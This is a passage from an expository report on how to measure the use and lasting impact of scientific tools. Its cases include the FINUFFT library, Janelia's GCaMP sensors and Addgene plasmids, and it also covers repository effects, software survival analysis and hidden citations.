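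They advise developers to decide what a tool is for, and which measures would show that it was working, before looking at the data, so that they aren't tempted to report whichever number looks best. Developers should also give more weight to repeated use than to first downloads. They advise funders to compare a tool only with others of its kind, and to pay for maintenance and evaluation as well as new software.

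Afiaz and colleagues also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. If Flatiron based programmers' promotions on downloads, a programmer could easily inflate the count by scheduling an automated build that downloads the software every ten minutes. The number of calculations users complete would be harder to inflate, though a determined programmer could do it.

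### Programs inside other programs

A dependency is a program that another program needs in order to run. Developers normally declare their program's dependencies in a file so that a computer can install them automatically. A website can read thousands of these files and count how many packages rely on each library. A well-made package declares only the dependencies it needs, so the count reflects real reliance, including on libraries that users never see. S4Vectors, for example, is a Bioconductor package that many others need for technical reasons, although few biologists would install it on purpose.

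A package that uses a library directly is a direct dependent, and a package that uses one of those packages is an indirect dependent. Indirect dependents matter because most of a library's users may reach it through two or three layers of other people's code. But a dependent may be a weekend project with no users. Counting dependents also misses much of the software's use in science. Willis reported Howison's point that researchers often run separate programs one after another, connected only by a script. A script on someone's laptop doesn't declare its dependencies, so it isn't counted.

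### FINUFFT

FINUFFT shows how widely these measures can differ. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The standard quick method, the fast Fourier transform, needs evenly spaced data, but MRI scanners and networks of radio telescopes often produce uneven data. Barnett, Magland and af Klinteberg (2018), in *A parallel non-uniform fast Fourier transform library*, presented FINUFFT as a fast way to handle it. The program spreads each measurement over the nearby points of a fine, regular grid, runs an ordinary fast transform on the grid, and corrects for the spreading. Part of its speed comes from the simple mathematical curve, or kernel, that determines the spreading.

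| Measure of FINUFFT | Count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the Julia version in 30 days | 127 | June 2026 |
| Downloads of one file from a third party's conda copy | 1,139 | October 2025 |
| People who had reported a problem or asked a question on GitHub | 59 | January 2025 |
| Citing items in a mathematics database | 19 | February 2026 |
| Citing items in the same database | 68 | April 2026 |
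| Python packages that depend on it | 16 | 2025 |
| Julia packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly | 10 | June 2026 |
| Packages on its developers' own list of dependents | 20 | 2026 |

Download counts may be a poor guide to FINUFFT's importance in Julia, a language for scientific computing. The statistics page *FINUFFT* lists 127 downloads in 30 days, while *NFFT*, a page on the same site, lists 3,589 for a rival that does the same job. But in February 2026 the site listed only 354 for the rival, according to *NFFTTools*. Either the rival's users had multiplied tenfold in four months or something other than users was driving the count. FINUFFT's count was also nearly three times higher in another 30-day period, as *finufft_jll* shows.

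The ranking is different in Python when measured by the number of dependent packages. FINUFFT had 16 in 2025. PyNUFFT, another rival, had one in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage*, although people or machines downloaded it 2,429 times a month. A donor might consider closing FINUFFT down after seeing only the Julia downloads, or expanding the team after seeing only the Python dependents. The dates and the rivals differ, so neither comparison is very useful.

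Other sources add little information about how many people use finufft. Anaconda's *finufft* lists a third party's copy for conda users, in which one file had 1,139 downloads and several others had two or three. That pattern looks more like repeated downloads by one server than downloads by a thousand people. MacPorts' *finufft*, which covers a version for Apple computers, showed no statistics for a month in the winter of 2025–26. This might mean that nobody installed it or only that no user volunteered data. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / flatironinstitute / finufft issue stats* counted 189 reports and questions from 59 people on GitHub. Those 59 had almost certainly looked at the code, but the number of users who never posted is unknown.

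Citation counts are no steadier. MaRDI portal's *FINUFFT* page listed 19 citing items in February 2026 and 68 in April. Most of the rise must come from changes in the database, since mathematicians surely didn't discover the library all at once. The April list includes papers and also programs such as cuFINUFFT, FINUFFT's own version for graphics processors. ASCL (2024), a catalogue of astronomy software, links to one paper that used FINUFFT, but FINUFFT's developers know of at least seven astronomy packages that rely on it.

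FINUFFT's developers have tried to separate papers that use their library from those that only cite it. They list five that cite it but don't seem to use it, and they gave up tracking citations by hand in 2020. Their list of research that used the library includes a finance paper, Chang, Pienaar and Gebbie's *Malliavin-Mancino estimators implemented with non-uniform fast Fourier transforms* (2020). But Chang and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm, which they call naive, using FINUFFT's kernel. At least in that part of their work, they used an idea from FINUFFT rather than the library itself.

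Even the list of 20 dependents needs care. At least four come from Flatiron or from FINUFFT's own developers, including a package that a Flatiron summer intern wrote in 2017, so they aren't evidence that outsiders chose the library. Another, a program for analysing maps of the sphere, may have switched to a different library, DUCC. DUCC's author uses a slightly altered form of FINUFFT's kernel, so FINUFFT may still influence the program even if the program no longer depends on it.

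The strongest evidence would be a scientific result that nobody could have produced without the software. The best-known candidate is the first image of a black hole, released in 2019. Kazu Akiyama reconstructed it with SMILI, a program that uses FINUFFT as a key library. Medical physicists at Imperial College London have used FINUFFT to reconstruct moving MRI images 10 to 20 times faster, which is fast enough to guide radiotherapy while the patient is in the machine.

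FINUFFT approximates sums that a computer could work out one term at a time, so strictly speaking it makes nothing possible that was impossible before. But the number of terms can be enormous. One radar-imaging study on the developers' list converts between about 8.1 million grid points and 313,300 measurements, which would take 2.5 trillion terms for each transform. Researchers would want to avoid doing that repeatedly, but they could also avoid it by using one of FINUFFT's rivals.

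An evaluator would therefore need to ask the people who got these results how long the calculation would have taken with the next best library. If it would have taken twice as long, FINUFFT saved them some computer time, but if it would have taken a hundred times as long, they might never have tried it. The developers of two of the dependent packages report speed-ups of up to about a hundredfold, but at least one comparison was with the field's standard code, which may not have been the fastest alternative.

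### Astrometry.net

Flatiron's claim to FINUFFT is simple, because the software's principal author works there and wrote it there with colleagues. Its claim to Astrometry.net is harder to assess, because astronomers published the method in 2010, six years before the institute opened. Astrometry.net identifies exactly which part of the night sky a photograph shows, even if the file's information about where the telescope was pointing is missing or wrong. The Simons Foundation includes it in Flatiron's software catalogue without a date or names.

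A fairer rule than claiming all or none of Astrometry.net's use would be for Flatiron to claim only the use of versions released after it became involved. If being in the catalogue were enough to claim all use, an institute could raise its score by hiring the developer of a popular program. Claiming none would ignore any work Flatiron's staff have done since. The rule is hard to apply to papers because barely a quarter of software mentions give a version. Astrometry.net is also meant to run as a web service, and people who use a program through a website nearly always get the latest version. Flatiron would therefore get credit for nearly all web use, even if its staff had made only a trivial change.

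The history of the code would be more informative. Such projects usually keep a record of every change and who made it, and Howison and colleagues suggest treating each contributor's employer as a proxy for who paid for the work. For Astrometry.net, this would show when people at Flatiron began contributing and how much of the present code is theirs. It would still undervalue whoever thought of the method, because a good idea may take up fewer lines than later edits to the manual.

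## Reagents, instruments and datasets used in other laboratories

Proteins, dyes and living flies have to be shipped, and the sender usually keeps a record of who asked for them. Many of these shipments go through repositories, which store materials that one laboratory has made and send copies to others. Janelia relies on several. Addgene, a non-profit, distributes plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry a gene into cells. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center keeps and ships live fruit flies.

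Addgene charges $65 a plasmid, according to Written Description's *Samantha Zyontz on CRISPR adoption* (2018), and that price probably discourages idle requests. Automated builds can inflate software download counts but not plasmid requests. A plasmid request is therefore better evidence of interest than a software download, though it doesn't show that anyone got a result.

The fullest figures for Janelia are those that Rubin and O'Shea gave in 2019.

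| Tool | Distribution by 2019 | Use that the figures miss |
|---|---|---|
| GCaMP sensors | Over 4,800 plasmids sent out by Addgene; over 3,600 citations to three papers | Viruses and mice from other suppliers |
| Fluorescent dyes | Over 5,600 samples to more than 900 laboratories | Purchases of commercial versions |
| Fly lines for switching on a gene in chosen cells | 1,500 laboratories supplied by Bloomington; over 2,700 companion plasmids sent out by Addgene | Flies that one laboratory gives to another |
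| Microscopes and other instruments | Over 270 licences; four microscopes on sale or on the way | Researchers who use an instrument that another laboratory built |

A more recent total covers only Addgene. In April 2025, Addgene's *HHMI, Janelia Research Campus* listed 672 reagents from 28 Janelia scientists, which other laboratories had requested 61,303 times. The table's two plasmid figures add up to about 7,500, but they cover only two families of tools, so the difference doesn't show how much demand has grown.

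In September 2025 Addgene offered 163,601 plasmids and a much smaller number of viruses and antibodies, which had received about 2.3 million requests in all. The average was about 14 requests per item, compared with 91 for Janelia's items. Janelia's average could still come from a few very popular GCaMP plasmids and hundreds that hardly anyone requests. Addgene could settle this by publishing the median for Janelia's items.

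One repository's records can also omit the first users. SciCrunch's *pAAV.CAG.GCaMP6s.WPRE.SV40* (2025) notes that another supplier, the Penn Vector Core, used to offer this GCaMP plasmid. In December 2020, when the newer jGCaMP8 sensors were nearly ready, Janelia Research Campus planned to distribute the first viruses itself and have Addgene handle long-term distribution from the following spring. The Jackson Laboratory supplies mice whose nerve cells already make GCaMP, so a laboratory that breeds them may never order a plasmid.

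Repeat orders are a better measure of continued use for some materials than for others. Dyes and viruses run out, so a laboratory that reorders them is presumably still using them. But flies breed, and bacteria will copy a plasmid overnight, so a laboratory can order either once and use it for ten years. An evaluator who looked only at repeat orders would therefore underestimate how long Janelia's flies had stayed in use compared with its dyes.

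### Ordering, trying, succeeding and continuing

The best evidence on how many orders lead to published work comes from CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Addgene was its main distributor to academic scientists between 2012 and 2016. Neil Thompson and Samantha Zyontz, then at MIT, matched orders placed with Addgene to scientists' later publications.

Written Description reports that 1.81 per cent of 164,993 US authors who published in genetic engineering ordered CRISPR tools in 2012–14, and that 11.3 per cent of those who ordered went on to publish with CRISPR. That is about 3,000 people who ordered and 340 who published, so using orders to measure successful use would have overestimated it about ninefold.

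The other 2,660 did not all fail. Some may have stored the plasmids and never used them, while others may have tried the tool and given up, or got it to work too late to be counted in the study. The records don't show which of these happened. *Addgene Data Hub*, which describes a platform for sharing test results on Addgene's viruses and antibodies, says that publications rarely report negative results. The order is therefore usually the only record of a laboratory that spent six months failing to make a reagent work.

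Thompson and Zyontz also asked whether being near the inventors, who worked in Berkeley, California, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped. Among researchers of similar quality, those in the two cities were no more likely than others to order the tool. But researchers in Cambridge, where CRISPR first worked in mammalian cells, were more likely to turn an order for mammalian work into a paper. Places that specialised in bacterial CRISPR had a similar advantage in bacteria. Mail order gave everybody the same access to the plasmids, but the practical knowledge of how to use them stayed concentrated around the people who had it first. *Making the cut* (Zyontz, 2019) concludes that access to a complex new tool doesn't automatically bring the ability to use it.

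One way to get that knowledge is to work with someone who has it. In *Running with (CRISPR) Scissors*, Zyontz (2019) studied research teams that applied CRISPR to human diseases, some of which affect cells that are much harder to edit. Teams working on those diseases had a larger share of members who knew CRISPR but were new to the disease. The share was higher still in later papers on the same diseases, so teams still needed specialists after the first success.

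The 11.3 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to other tools, because it comes from the first two or three years of an unusually demanding one. Zyontz points out that makers often build more of the necessary knowledge into a tool over time. Early users of the statistics program Stata, for example, had to program advanced models themselves, but later versions included them.

Janelia's project teams exist to do this kind of work on prototypes. HHMI could test whether they succeed by comparing the share of a tool's orders that led to a paper before and after a team took it over. A licence to build a microscope is probably a weaker sign of use than an order for a plasmid, because the laboratory must still find the parts, the money and somebody who can align the optics.

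Continued use of a tool is harder to detect than a first success with it. Shepard reports in *CRISPR Deposits, Distributions, and Other Stats* that laboratories requested CRISPR plasmids 326,557 times between 2012 and 2025, and that yearly requests have leveled off. This steady demand could come from the same laboratories starting new projects or from new laboratories replacing those that gave up. To find out which, an evaluator would have to check whether individual laboratories were still publishing with the tool several years after their first paper using it.

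Requests can't be converted into papers at a fixed rate either. Shepard counts over 30,000 citations for the CRISPR plasmids, or about 11 requests per citation. Janelia's 2019 figures for GCaMP give about 1.3 plasmids per citation. This doesn't show that GCaMP plasmids were eight times as productive, because researchers who got GCaMP from another supplier or only mentioned it may also have cited the papers, and a laboratory may order several CRISPR plasmids for a single experiment.

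### Breadth and depth

A tool's breadth is the number of laboratories that use it, and its depth is how much of their work depends on it. Janelia's figures for flies show only breadth. Its figures for GCaMP plasmids count shipments, so they show neither. Janelia Research Campus' *GCaMP6 and jGCaMP7 Fluorescent Calcium Sensors* lists four variants of the jGCaMP7 sensor, each available in four kinds of plasmid for different experiments. A laboratory might order all four variants to find out which works best, and would then count as four orders.

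The dye figures come closest to showing both, with about six samples per laboratory. But 900 laboratories could have taken about six each, or 100 could have taken 48 each and the other 800 only one, for the same total of 5,600. Janelia presumably knows which is closer to the truth, and publishing the distribution would be more informative than the total.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 laboratories use one tool in 5% of their papers, and 50 laboratories use another in all of theirs. If each laboratory publishes four papers a year, both tools contribute to 200 papers a year. Losing the first tool would inconvenience many people, but losing the second might mean that 50 laboratories have to change what they study.

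Lists of citing papers give some idea of depth, but only if someone reads the papers. Addgene keeps such a list for each plasmid. Its list for one version of jGCaMP7, *pGP-AAV-syn-jGCaMP7f-WPRE Citations*, has 74 entries, including a study of how the auditory cortex represents sounds and one of graphene oxide as a way to deliver drugs to the nervous system. The first may have depended on the sensor throughout and the second may have needed it for only one check, but each counts as one entry. An evaluator could draw 50 laboratories at random from a repository's records and read each one's last ten papers, which would take a few weeks and give estimates of both breadth and depth.

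### Dividing the credit for GCaMP

GCaMP is a protein that glows more brightly when it binds the calcium that flows into a firing nerve cell. Junichi Nakai and colleagues in Japan made the first GCaMP in 2001. Janelia's scientists later made much better versions, which are the ones in Janelia's figures.

Each version of the GCaMP sensor reuses most of the one before. SciCrunch describes GCaMP6s as GCaMP3 with a few changes to individual amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. Janelia then built jGCaMP8 on GCaMP6 and jGCaMP7. Different ways of dividing the credit for an experiment that uses one of these sensors give very different answers.

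The simplest rule is to credit whoever made the version that the laboratory ordered. Janelia would then get all the credit, although its engineers started from Nakai's design. Crediting the original inventor instead would give Nakai credit for experiments that his own protein was too weak to support. Credit could also be traced back further, since his design contains a fluorescent protein that other scientists had found in a jellyfish.

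The share of the final protein that each group contributed is a poor measure of credit. Janelia would get almost no credit, because its engineers changed only a small part of the protein. But those few changes may be the reason that most laboratories use it.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a more principled method. It averages how much each contributor adds on joining, over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose that 100 laboratories would use Nakai's version if it were the only one, 1,000 use the improved version, and Janelia could not have made a sensor without Nakai's design.

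| Order of joining | Added by Nakai | Added by Janelia |
|---|---|---|
| Nakai first | 100 | 900 |
| Janelia first | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average | 550 | 450 |

The shares add up to 1,000, so nobody counts a laboratory twice. But they depend on a guess about what Janelia would have done without Nakai. If Janelia's engineers could have built a different sensor that 400 laboratories would have used, Nakai's share falls to 350 and Janelia's rises to 650. Nobody can observe how many laboratories would have used that sensor, so the method shows more precisely what people disagree about but doesn't settle it.

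To decide whether the GCaMP team was worth paying for, HHMI needs to know how much better Janelia's versions were than what laboratories already had, but it doesn't need an exact share. Addgene's orders can help, because laboratories that choose a new version over an old one at the same price show that they think the improvement is real. Some will stay with the old version so that they can compare new recordings with earlier ones, so the switch probably understates the improvement. Even so, HHMI would learn more from a chart of requests by version and year than from the 3,600 citations.

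### What a repository adds

Some of the credit for GCaMP may also belong to the repositories. In *Addgene depositors get more citations*, Zyontz and Thompson compared 2,596 papers that had plasmids at Addgene to about 1.3 million others published between 2005 and 2015. The depositors' papers had about four times as many citations. *Nature* was over-represented among the depositors' papers, so Zyontz and Thompson reweighted the others to match the mix of journals, and the ratio fell to between two and three.

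They doubted that depositing caused all of the remaining gap. Scientists may be more likely to deposit plasmids they expect others to want, and the papers describing those plasmids would have been popular anyway. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by which papers are in the group rather than by the repository.

Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, found a way to separate the effect of keeping materials in a shared repository from the popularity of the materials themselves. They studied the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a very large repository of cells and microbes in Virginia, which acquired three specialist collections from research institutes in the early 1980s and 1994. Two moved because of funding pressures at the institutes that kept them, and the third because the scientist who ran it changed jobs, so none moved because its materials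 had become popular. Furman and Stern linked the materials to 108 papers and matched each paper with a similar one from the same journal and year.

Furman and Stern then compared how citations changed in the two groups. Suppose that papers whose materials moved went from 10 citations a year to 9, while the matched papers went from 5 to 3. The first group kept 90 per cent of its citations and the second kept 60 per cent, so the move raised citations 50 per cent above what they would otherwise have been (0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5), even though they fell. Their statistical model makes the same kind of comparison while adjusting for each paper's age, the calendar year and lasting differences between papers.

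Moving materials to ATCC raised citations to the associated papers by 57 to 135 per cent, depending on the version of the model. The gain was about 40 per cent in the first years and more than 125 per cent after ten. The selection effect was also large. In one version, papers whose materials moved were already getting 112 per cent more citations than their matches, and the move added just over 70 per cent. A simple comparison of the two groups would have attributed both effects to ATCC.

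Furman and Stern tested whether the gain arose merely because people used ATCC's catalogue to choose which of a scientist's papers to cite. If so, citations to closely related papers by the same scientists should have fallen, but they rose too. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98 per cent, which suggests that the materials were reaching new people. The gain was 116 per cent for papers outside the leading journals and 70 per cent for those in them, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. The difference may be because ATCC's checks on the identity of its cells reassured people who had less reason to trust a lesser-known journal.

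The study's main weakness is that its 108 papers come from only three moves, with 102 from the two in the early 1980s. If some outside event made tumour research more popular at that time, many of the papers would have benefited together, and the matched papers would only partly correct for this. The materials were also publicly available before they moved, so the study measures the gain from a bigger and better-run repository. The gain from sharing something previously kept in a private freezer could be larger.

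Furman and Stern also roughly estimated the cost. Adding a material to ATCC cost at most about $10,000. A typical paper from a top biology department would gain about 17 citations over five years from the deposit, at roughly $600 each, while new research cost about $2,900 per citation. Depending on the kind of paper, new research cost from three to more than ten times as much per citation as the repository. MIT News reported only the factor of ten. Even the factor of three overstates the repository's advantage, because a deposit can only add citations to research that somebody has already paid for. Still, the estimate suggests that once a campus has made a good reagent, paying someone to check and ship it is worth the cost.

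### Datasets

Like a reagent, a dataset can take years of laboratory work to make, but people can copy it as freely as software, without placing an order. Janelia puts many of its datasets on Figshare, a public website for research files, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Open Science*. Download counts from such sites have much the same faults as download counts for software.

*Collaboration and reuse as a result of sharing data* (Stringer and Hardeman, 2019) describes how people used one shared dataset. Carsen Stringer, a neuroscientist at Janelia, worked with Marius Pachitariu and colleagues at University College London on ways to record tens of thousands of mouse nerve cells at once, and they shared the processed recordings. Other researchers used the data to develop statistical methods for large recordings or to compare activity in the mouse visual cortex with activity in zebrafish.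 The University of Bristol used the recordings in a data-analysis challenge.

These uses differ in how much they depended on the data. Testing a statistical method required a large recording, but another one would probably have worked. The comparison between species needed mouse recordings detailed enough to set beside the zebrafish data, and there may have been few of those in 2019. The Bristol challenge may have trained people who later did their own research, but no citation count would show it.

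Stringer's account is useful for showing how a dataset can be reused, but she was describing her own data, and three examples can't show how common reuse is. A fairer test would be to go through every paper that cites the dataset and count how many analysed it and how many only used it to check a method. The credit would also need to be divided between Janelia and University College London, which shared the work.

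Some uses of a dataset appear only in the records of another tool. One of Janelia's project teams is mapping the wiring of the fruit-fly brain. A biologist might look up a cell on the map, see which other cells it connects to, and then order the fly line that switches on a gene in one of them. Bloomington would record the order, and Janelia would count another laboratory using its flies, but the map's role would go unrecorded unless the biologist cited it.

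## How long a tool or an idea lasts

A tool can disappear from laboratories while most of its design stays in use, so a donor who asks only whether people still use the original will sometimes underestimate how long it lasts.

Ten years after its release, a tool may be in one of four states. People may still use it. A better descendant may have replaced it, as each version of GCaMP is meant to replace the one before. Other tools may have absorbed it so fully that people rely on it without knowing its name. Or people may have abandoned it and left no trace of it in later work.

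A drop in citations doesn't clearly show what happened to a tool. If the paper describing a program got 200 citations in its best year and 40 in its tenth, users may have stopped citing it because everyone in the field knows the program, or they may have moved to a new version and now cite that version's paper. They may be running the program inside a larger package and citing the package instead, or they may have stopped using the program.

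A fall in citations is also normal for almost every paper, so an evaluator needs other evidence to learn what happened to a tool. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) studied the citation histories of 22 million papers and estimated that citations to nearly 90 per cent of them had already dropped sharply from their peak year.

| Fate | Where the citations may have gone | Evidence to look for |
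|---|---|---|
| Still used | Nowhere, or to a review article | Repeat orders, requests for help, runs on shared computers |
| Replaced by a better descendant | To the descendant's paper | Parts of the old design in the new one |
| Absorbed | To the larger tool | Dependency lists, copied code or algorithms |
| Abandoned | Nowhere, or to an unrelated tool | No sign of any of the above |

Abandonment doesn't mean that the money was wasted. A program written to analyse one experiment has done its job when the experiment is over.

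### Tools that are too young to judge

An institute can estimate how long its tools last with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Averaging the lifetimes of only the tools no longer in use would leave out those still in use. Survival analysis includes both, and counts each tool for as long as anyone has followed it. A four-year-old tool still in use therefore counts as four years of use and is not assumed to have lasted ten.

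Suppose an institute has released ten tools. Users abandoned two in the third year after release and one in the sixth. Three others are still in use but came out only four years ago, and the remaining four have lasted more than six years. To estimate the chance that a tool survives six years, the institute calculates, for each year in which users abandoned a tool, what share of the tools it was still following survived that year.

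| Year after release | Tools still followed | Abandoned | Share surviving that year | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

This is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It counts the three young tools in year 3, which they survived, but not in year 6, which they haven't reached. Seven of the ten tools are still in use, which gives a simple proportion of 0.70, but that figure assumes the three young tools will all last through their fifth and sixth years. Leaving those three out gives four out of seven, or 0.57, which is too low because it ignores that they lasted through year 3.

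With so few tools, the estimate is fragile. If users had abandoned two tools in year 6, it would have been 0.48. The estimate also assumes that young tools face the same risks as older ones did. If the institute has since halved its maintenance team, the young tools will probably do worse than the estimated 0.64.

### How long scientific software survives

The largest recent study of this kind is by Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think*. They used a language model to read the introductory files of public software projects and pick out 18,247 scientific ones. They treated a project as abandoned if nobody had changed its code in the six months before their data ended in 2023, and used the date of the last change as the date of abandonment. By that definition, about 64 per cent of the projects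 had been abandoned.

The average project lasted 6.44 years. This is the area under the survival curve over 15 years, so it excludes any time a project lasted beyond its fifteenth year. In the example of the ten tools, the area over the first six years is three years at 1.0 plus three at 0.8, or 5.4 years. Lifetimes varied with the kind of software.

| Kind of software | Average life within 15 years | Projects with at least one dependent |
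|---|---|---|
| Code for one publication | 3.94 years | 11% |
| Tools for one scientific field | 6.52 years | 26% |
| Infrastructure for many fields | 7.44 years | 37% |

A general library such as FINUFFT would probably belong in the bottom row. But the language model often put projects in the wrong row. When people checked a sample, only 60 per cent of the projects it had labelled infrastructure were infrastructure. Errors like these usually make differences between groups look smaller, so the true gap may be wider.

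Malviya Thakur and colleagues also compared the scientific projects with twice as many non-scientific ones of similar size, activity and age. At any age, the scientific projects were about 8 per cent less likely to be abandoned. The difference is small, but it goes against the common belief that scientists' software is especially short-lived.

That belief may come partly from studies that counted different kinds of projects. Malviya Thakur and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Hasselbring and colleagues, which found a median lifespan of 15 days for code in computational science. That study included scripts that somebody uploaded once to accompany a paper and never meant to update. Malviya Thakur and colleagues left out small and inactive projects, so their sample leans towards software that several people cared about. A donor who quotes either figure should check which kind of project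 the institute mostly produces.

Code changes are also an imperfect sign that a tool is still in use. A program that does one mathematical job correctly may need no changes for a year, and a project whose code changes often may have no users. Malviya Thakur and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they tried longer periods of inactivity, up to two years. That accounts for developers who take breaks, but not for finished programs that people keep using for a decade.

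They also found that recently started projects faced a higher risk of abandonment than older ones, after adjusting for size and other features. If this is right, survival figures based on software from 2010 overstate how long software from 2022 will last.

### Dead links and failed installations

In *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability*, Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019) tested 36,702 web links to software and data from biology papers published between 2005 and 2017. Almost 28 per cent no longer worked. The figure was 41.9 per cent for links published before 2012 and 17.5 per cent for later ones.

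A tool may still be available when its link no longer works. Its developers may have moved to another university and taken the software with them, and a reader may find it quickly by searching for its name. A working link may also lead to a program that no longer runs, so Mangul and colleagues asked students to install 98 other published tools, with up to two hours for each. The students installed 51 per cent of them within 15 minutes and could not install 28 per cent at all. Common problems included folder paths that existed only on the developer's computer and dependencies that were no longer available.

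An experienced programmer could presumably have installed some of the tools that the students could not, but many biologists who need these tools are not experienced programmers. The tools that the students did install had more citations. Easy installation may attract users, or developers may put more work into installation when their tools already have users.

### What maintenance adds

Mangul and colleagues point out that universities reward people for publishing new programs, not for keeping old ones working. Janelia and Flatiron can pay permanent staff to maintain software, so it would be useful to know how much longer this makes a tool last.

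The evidence that the way a tool is distributed affects how long it lasts is indirect. In the installation test, every tool available through a package manager (a service such as Bioconda that fetches a program and everything it needs) installed successfully, while 32 per cent of the others failed. GitHub links worked 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent for links to sites other than GitHub and SourceForge. Part of that gap exists because GitHub links are newer, since few biologists used GitHub before 2012. But the GitHub figure is also well above the 82.5 per cent for all links published since 2012, so hosting there probably helps. Moving code to a public host takes an afternoon, so a donor can still do it when closing a programme.

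Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that projects also lasted longer if they had more core developers or more programs depending on them. Projects with a core developer at a US government (.gov) address had a 14 per cent lower risk of abandonment, and those with one at a US university (.edu) address had an 8 per cent higher risk. They suggest that government laboratories offer more stability, while students and postdoctoral researchers come and go. Janelia and Flatiron addresses use neither ending, so the study can't show whether donor-funded campuses are more like government laboratories or universities in this respect.

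None of these comparisons shows that maintenance made the tools last longer. Volunteers are more likely to package a tool that people already use, and programmers prefer to depend on projects that look well maintained. A donor with 40 ageing tools and enough money to maintain 20 could test the effect of maintenance by choosing the 20 at random and comparing the two groups five years later. Some users of the tools not chosen would be annoyed, but half the tools would have lost their support anyway.

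### Ideas that everyone knows

An idea has no server logs and needs no repairs. It can also become so familiar that people stop crediting its source. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" and regarded it as the highest form of recognition. For example, physicists who write about general relativity seldom cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, tried to measure how much credit disappears in this way. They collected the sentences surrounding citations in hundreds of thousands of physics papers and used a statistical model to group phrases with the papers cited beside them into topics. They called a phrase a catchphrase if more than 95 per cent of its occurrences belonged to one topic. They counted a paper as foundational to a topic if more than 5 per cent of the topic's phrases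 occurred beside a citation to it. They then counted the papers that used a catchphrase without citing any of its topic's foundational papers, and called these hidden citations.

A hidden citation is a mention of an idea without a citation of the paper that introduced it. One study of hidden citations identified 343 topics, whose foundational papers had an average of 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8. The chance that an author who mentioned a topic would also cite its origin fell by about 20 per cent over 20 years, and it was lowest for the most discussed topics.

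Doubling an institute's citations to account for hidden ones would be a mistake, because the ratio of hidden to ordinary citations varies a great deal. Meng and colleagues estimate that a topic with 5,000 ordinary citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones. They also warn that their method works for topics but is imprecise for single papers. It needs a phrase that refers only to one discovery, and many good ideas never acquire one. Hidden citations can still credit the original indirectly. In most of the topics they examined closely, about 60 per cent of the hidden citations came with a reference to something that itself cited the original, often a review or a textbook.

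Conversely, authors sometimes cite the paper behind a database or program without naming the tool, to support a general point such as a fact about the structure of RNA. A citation count would include the citing papers, but a search for the tool's name would miss them.

### Tracing ideas through words

In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) searched the titles and abstracts, rather than the reference lists, of about 75 million papers published between 1901 and 2023 for words and phrases that had never appeared before. They credited each one to the first paper that used it and counted the later papers that reused it. "Apoptosis", a form of cell death, appeared in 495,985 later papers, and "optical coherence tomography", a way of imaging tissue with light, in 42,324.

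Each new word a paper introduces adds one point to its score, plus one point for every later paper that reuses the word. A paper that introduces two words, one reused by 30 later papers and the other by four, scores 31 + 5 = 36. Arts and colleagues tested their measures on papers that had won Nobel Prizes and on review articles, which should contain few new ideas. They report that the measures did better than older ones based on citations.

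Papers that reused a new word were about 53 times as likely to cite the paper that introduced it as similar papers that didn't use the word. Even so, only a small minority of the papers that reused the word cited the original paper, and that share fell over time. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding, although the two studies used different methods and mostly different data.

The two studies disagree about where an idea starts, however. Meng and colleagues found that for 78.8 per cent of their foundational papers, the catchphrase was missing from the title and abstract, usually because other scientists coined it later. Arts and colleagues' method would credit such a phrase to whoever first put it in an abstract. The method may therefore be good for measuring how far an idea has spread but poor for identifying whose idea it was. An institute could partly avoid the problem by starting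 from its own papers and asking people in the field which phrases came from those papers.

*Measuring discursive influence across scholarship* (Gerow, Hu and colleagues, 2018) examines whole vocabularies instead of single words. Its model tracks how a field's mix of words changes over time and assigns influence to documents whose language anticipated the change, accounting for who wrote them and where they appeared. Gerow and colleagues argue that citations follow a rigid "news cycle" and can miss slow or indirect influence. But a paper can anticipate a change without causing it. For example, two groups may have responded to the same new instrument, and the model would credit the one that published first.

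Some ideas hardly appear in words. For example, a search of abstracts would not find the diagrams that physicists keep drawing after they stop using ITensor.

### Papers recognised late

Some papers attract little notice for decades and then become popular. Bibliometricians call them sleeping beauties. Ke and colleagues measured how strongly each paper fits this pattern by drawing a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to those in its peak year. For every year up to the peak, they took the gap between the line and the actual count, divided it by the actual count (or by one if the count was zero), and added up the results. A paper with no citations for four years and four in the fifth would score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while one whose citations rose by one a year from zero to the same peak would score zero.

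Citations of the 15 highest-scoring papers took off between 46 and 101 years after publication. Several of these papers describe methods. Citations of a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide took off in 2007, and those of a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to scattered points, took off in 2002. Pearson's paper is an early account of principal component analysis, which statisticians had already been using for decades by 2002. The rise therefore partly reflects a new habit of citing Pearson, and a late burst of citations doesn't prove that nobody had used the idea before.

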